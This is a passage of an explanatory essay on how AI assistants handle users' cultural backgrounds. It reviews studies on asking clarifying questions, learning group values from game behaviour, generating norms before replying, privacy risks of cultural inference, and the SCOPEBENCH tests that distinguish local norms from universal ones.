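Models can learn to ask better questions. M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details and rewrote the rest as short requests. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to question a simulated user who knew the full description, rewarding it for recovering the hidden details. In 456 sessions with 76 real people, the trained assistant helped them match a reference picture more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

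Developers could hide facts about a user's society in the same way. But a language model would probably simulate the user, and its idea of how a Moroccan would answer could be as parochial as the assistant's. The people in the experiment also had a picture in front of them, so they could easily answer questions about it.

Real users often can't state their preferences without help. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as neckline and material. Everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

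The researchers then built a shopping test in which simulated users had the same difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when it had all the user's preferences from the start. When users had to discover their preferences during the conversation, they ended up with the right item only 28% of the time after five turns. No model exceeded 56% in any of the three product categories.

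Customs seem likely to cause the same trouble. A newcomer to Tehran who has never heard of *taarof* cannot say whether a taxi driver's offer calls for it. In the dinner example, if only half of users could say what their colleague would expect, the value of the question would fall from 6 to 3. The question would still be worth asking, but a less important one would not be. An assistant might do better to show the user two versions of the refusal and explain who would prefer each.

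The wording of the question also matters. "What is your culture?" is hard to answer, and the answer would reveal more than the assistant needs. The assistant could instead ask the woman who keeps her savings in cash, "Is there a bank you can easily get to?" Her answer would tell it what it needs to know, whatever country she lived in.

### Stating the assumption or giving several answers

An assistant can also answer straight away and say what it has assumed. If the guess is right, the user loses only the few seconds it takes to read the assumption. This suits drafts and advice, since the user can still object, but it does little if the assistant has already sent the message.

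It also works only for assumptions that the model can identify. In the headache experiment, the model could have mentioned location only if it had first identified that location mattered. General instructions to state assumptions may therefore produce many harmless remarks about currency and dates but omit the assumption about what a refusal means.

Giving several answers avoids choosing a country, but the lists can grow long. They also work better for telephone codes than for motives. If a reply gave six explanations of a neighbour's silence, each from a different society, the user would still have to work out which one applied.

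### Learning what each group values from its behaviour

These remedies help with one conversation at a time. A more ambitious approach is to learn a community's values by watching its members, as children do. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) tried this with reward inference in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*.

The participants, 300 adults living in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, played a simple version of the video game Overcooked. In it, two cooks make onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen. The left cook has onions close to the stove, while the right cook has to walk further. The left cook can help by leaving an onion on a "bridge" between the halves, but then has less time to make soup. Each player has a separate score. In the first round, participants played the left cook alongside a computer-controlled cook that called for help.

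Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The researchers then cut the recordings into 2,958 short sequences, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when they put it on the bridge or in their own pot. They trained a separate neural network on each group's sequences to give every situation in the game a reward, so that an agent seeking high rewards would behave like that group. The network trained on Latino players gave a higher reward to having an onion on the bridge.

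To test whether these values carried over, the researchers moved the onions and counters to create six new kitchens. They calculated the ratio of the average reward for sharing an onion to the average reward for cooking it. Without further training, the Latino-trained agent had the higher ratio in all six.

The experiment shows that the method can learn a difference between two groups and apply it to a slightly different situation. But all six kitchens were in the same game, and the researchers chose by hand which features the network could use, including whether there was an onion on the bridge. Nothing suggests that the learned rewards would predict behavior outside the game, such as who lends money to a cousin.

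The group averages are also a poor guide to individuals. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. If sharing followed a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61% of the time, though this estimate is rough because nobody can share fewer than zero onions. Men also shared more than women, and Oliveira and colleagues describe that difference as twice the size of the one between the cultural groups. If they had trained one agent on men and another on women, they might have found two "value systems" there too.

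Recent experience also affected how much people shared. In the second round, participants played the disadvantaged cook, and a computer-controlled partner helped half of them. In the third round, those who had received help shared about twice as much as before, while the others hardly changed. A system with data from only the third round might mistake the effect of recent treatment for a group's values.

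Armstrong and Mindermann's objection also applies here. The learning method assumes that players in both groups pursue rewards in the same noisily rational way, so it attributes any difference in behaviour to a difference in values. If some players shared because they took the call for help as an instruction, or because they had not realised that sharing would lose them time, the network would still record that they valued helping.

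### Training a model to supply the norms

An assistant can also put the relevant norms into words before answering. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between two models. A "generator" reads the user's request and writes down the norms that apply, and a "responder" uses them to reply. In one example, the user asks for advice about sunscreen, and the reply also suggests suitable clothing.

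The generator's training set had 1,290 examples based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. For many of the norms, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote three scenes: one before anybody has acted, one in which someone follows the norm and one in which someone breaks it. The generator had to name the same norm each time, which is meant to stop it from treating whatever people do in a scene as the local custom.

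The trained generator improved the replies of all 14 responders on a set of cultural questions called SafeWorld. The share of replies that included at least one expected norm rose by 14 to 36 percentage points, with the largest gains for the smallest models. But most of these scores came from an automatic judge. Zhang and colleagues also had two people score replies to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had written them:

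| Help given to a small responder (Qwen3.5-4B) | Replies with an expected norm, automatic judge | Same replies, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 51% |
| Responder trained directly on the scenes | 64% | 55% |
| Norms from an untrained generator shown three examples | 80% | 75% |
| Norms from the trained generator | 70% | 73% |

Writing down the norms first clearly helped. Training the generator did not clearly help more than putting three examples in its prompt, since the small difference between the last two rows could easily be chance. On the full set of questions, the trained generator did slightly better than the untrained one with examples, but Claude Opus 5.5, with no special training, included an expected norm more often than either. Developers may therefore get much of the benefit from a good prompt, as they did when they told models to infer the user's background before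 choosing units.

Responses earn credit on the measure for mentioning a norm, whether or not the user needed to hear it. Someone who only wanted to know which sunscreen to buy may not welcome advice on how to dress. The generator can also be wrong, and a mistake stated confidently could override the responder's correct information, as the false norms in Arif and colleagues' prompts often did.

### The case against adapting to a guessed culture

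Norm-writing, group rewards and local defaults all depend on treating a person as a member of a group. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method could present a country as culturally uniform, or turn a common practice into an obligation. They recommend letting users explain their circumstances, dispute a norm and decline advice based on it.

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, provide evidence that this worry is justified. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in questionnaires about their values, then said which values should take priority in specific situations, such as family disputes. The questionnaires predicted those priorities poorly, and the priorities could reverse from one topic to another. Even an assistant that knew a user's general outlook, and not just their nationality, would often misjudge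 what they cared about in a particular case.

When language models played members of the four communities, their answers varied less than real people's and reflected some subgroups more than others. An assistant that adapts to "Japanese values" might therefore suit one part of Japanese society and annoy the rest. The study may also overstate how much culture matters, because participants answered only questions they had rated as culturally distinctive. However, priorities within one community were more alike when the situations concerned the same topic, which offers some support for adapting.

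The formula for combining backgrounds is also a poor fit for people who have more than one. It gives each background a probability, as if the user belonged to exactly one and the assistant didn't know which. A woman who grew up in a Turkish family in Berlin may follow one set of conventions with her grandmother and another at work, so a 50% weight on each would not describe her. The assistant would need to know whom she was writing to, which is often easier to find out than her background.

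Adapting to local norms could do the most harm to people who disagree with them. Someone who wants to leave an engagement that their parents arranged may turn to an assistant because they can't discuss it at home, and an assistant that stressed family duty would be repeating what they had already heard. If such users are common, dissenters will make up a larger share of the people who ask about a custom than of the population, and even an accurate survey average would be a poor guide to what those users think.

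Inferring culture also requires attention to names, places and old conversations, which can expose private information. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes a user who has told ChatGPT about her pregnancy in one conversation and later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. Under OpenAI's new rules, the message must not mention the pregnancy. An adapted answer may also reveal a cultural guess without stating it. If an assistant starts leaving wine out of recipes after a remark about a mosque, anyone looking at the screen may learn what it has inferred about the user's religion, even if the inference is wrong.

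The usual reply to all these objections is that no alternative is neutral. An assistant that ignores a user's background still has to choose which emergency number to give, how direct to be and how to interpret a refusal. Its defaults often come from the model's assumptions about the United States, so declining to adapt leaves some users with another society's conventions.

The reply is right about the default, but it doesn't show that a guess based on nationality is better. Whether it is better depends on what the assistant is adapting. Knowing the country almost settles which units or tax rules to use, but knowing the society barely improved GPT-5's estimates of everyday norms. It seems sensible to adapt readily where a country has one official rule, and to ask or offer a choice where the answer depends on what a particular person means or wants. Local-language prompts and better data can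 narrow this difference, but their effects have been uneven so far.

### Local norms and universal protections

An assistant that adapts too little to local culture may tell a Brazilian never to stand chopsticks upright in rice, a rule of Chinese etiquette, while one that adapts too much may treat a beating as a local custom. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models for both errors, which it calls inflation (treating a local norm as universal) and deflation (treating a universal norm as local). Its 3,323 norms include 2,348 local ones from 49 countries and 975 that it classes as universal, such as the ban on torture.

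Which error dominated depended on how they asked:

| Test | Highest inflation rate of any model | Highest deflation rate of any model |
|---|---|---|
| Label a norm as universal or local | 8% | 70% |
| Say, for one country at a time, whether the norm is specifically tied to its culture | 33% | 2% |
| Assess a statement that contains the error (share of harmful responses) | 17% | 87% |

GPT-4.1 produced the 70%, while one Llama model wrongly labelled only 0.2% of the universal norms as local. Llama and Mistral models, which had done best at the labelling, had the highest inflation rates in the second test. A claim that models in general are too relativist, or too quick to impose local rules, would therefore depend heavily on which test was used.

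The reversal comes partly from how each test defines a mistake. In the second test, a model made an inflation error if it linked a norm to any country other than the one that had supplied it. Because neighbouring countries share customs, a correct link could count as an error. If a Japanese contributor supplied the rule about taking off shoes indoors, a model that also linked it to South Korea would be marked wrong, even though South Koreans follow the same rule. Deflation, however, was easy to avoid, since few models would link a ban on torture specifically to one country's culture.

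The labels are open to some doubt. Liang and colleagues kept a norm if two of three annotators confirmed its label, which removed about a quarter of the candidates. When two other people labelled 100 of the norms from scratch, they agreed well but not perfectly (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). Only 176 of the 975 universal norms came from human-rights documents. Existing safety and ethics benchmarks supplied 647, and if mostly Western researchers wrote those, some of the "universal" norms may be parochial too. The researchers acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about where the boundary lies.

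The third test has a different weakness, which is that GPT-5.5 both wrote the false statements and judged the responses. Two judges from other companies ranked the models in almost the same order on a sample, but adding judges could not correct for badly written statements. A statement that describes a universal norm as local can also be partly true. If a statement said that Swedes consider torture wrong, a model that agreed would be correct about Sweden and would only have failed to add that the norm applies everywhere. The 87% probably includes some responses like that.

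Even so, models that were better at labelling did not reliably respond better in conversation. The six Llama and Mistral models labelled at least 97% of the norms correctly, yet 40% to 42% of their responses to the false statements counted as harmful. GPT-4.1, the worst at labelling, did slightly better than all six, at 38%. Across the 21 models, labelling and conversation scores had almost no correlation (.09). A developer who taught a model which protections are universal would still have to check what the model tells a user whose family says that a beating is normal where they live.
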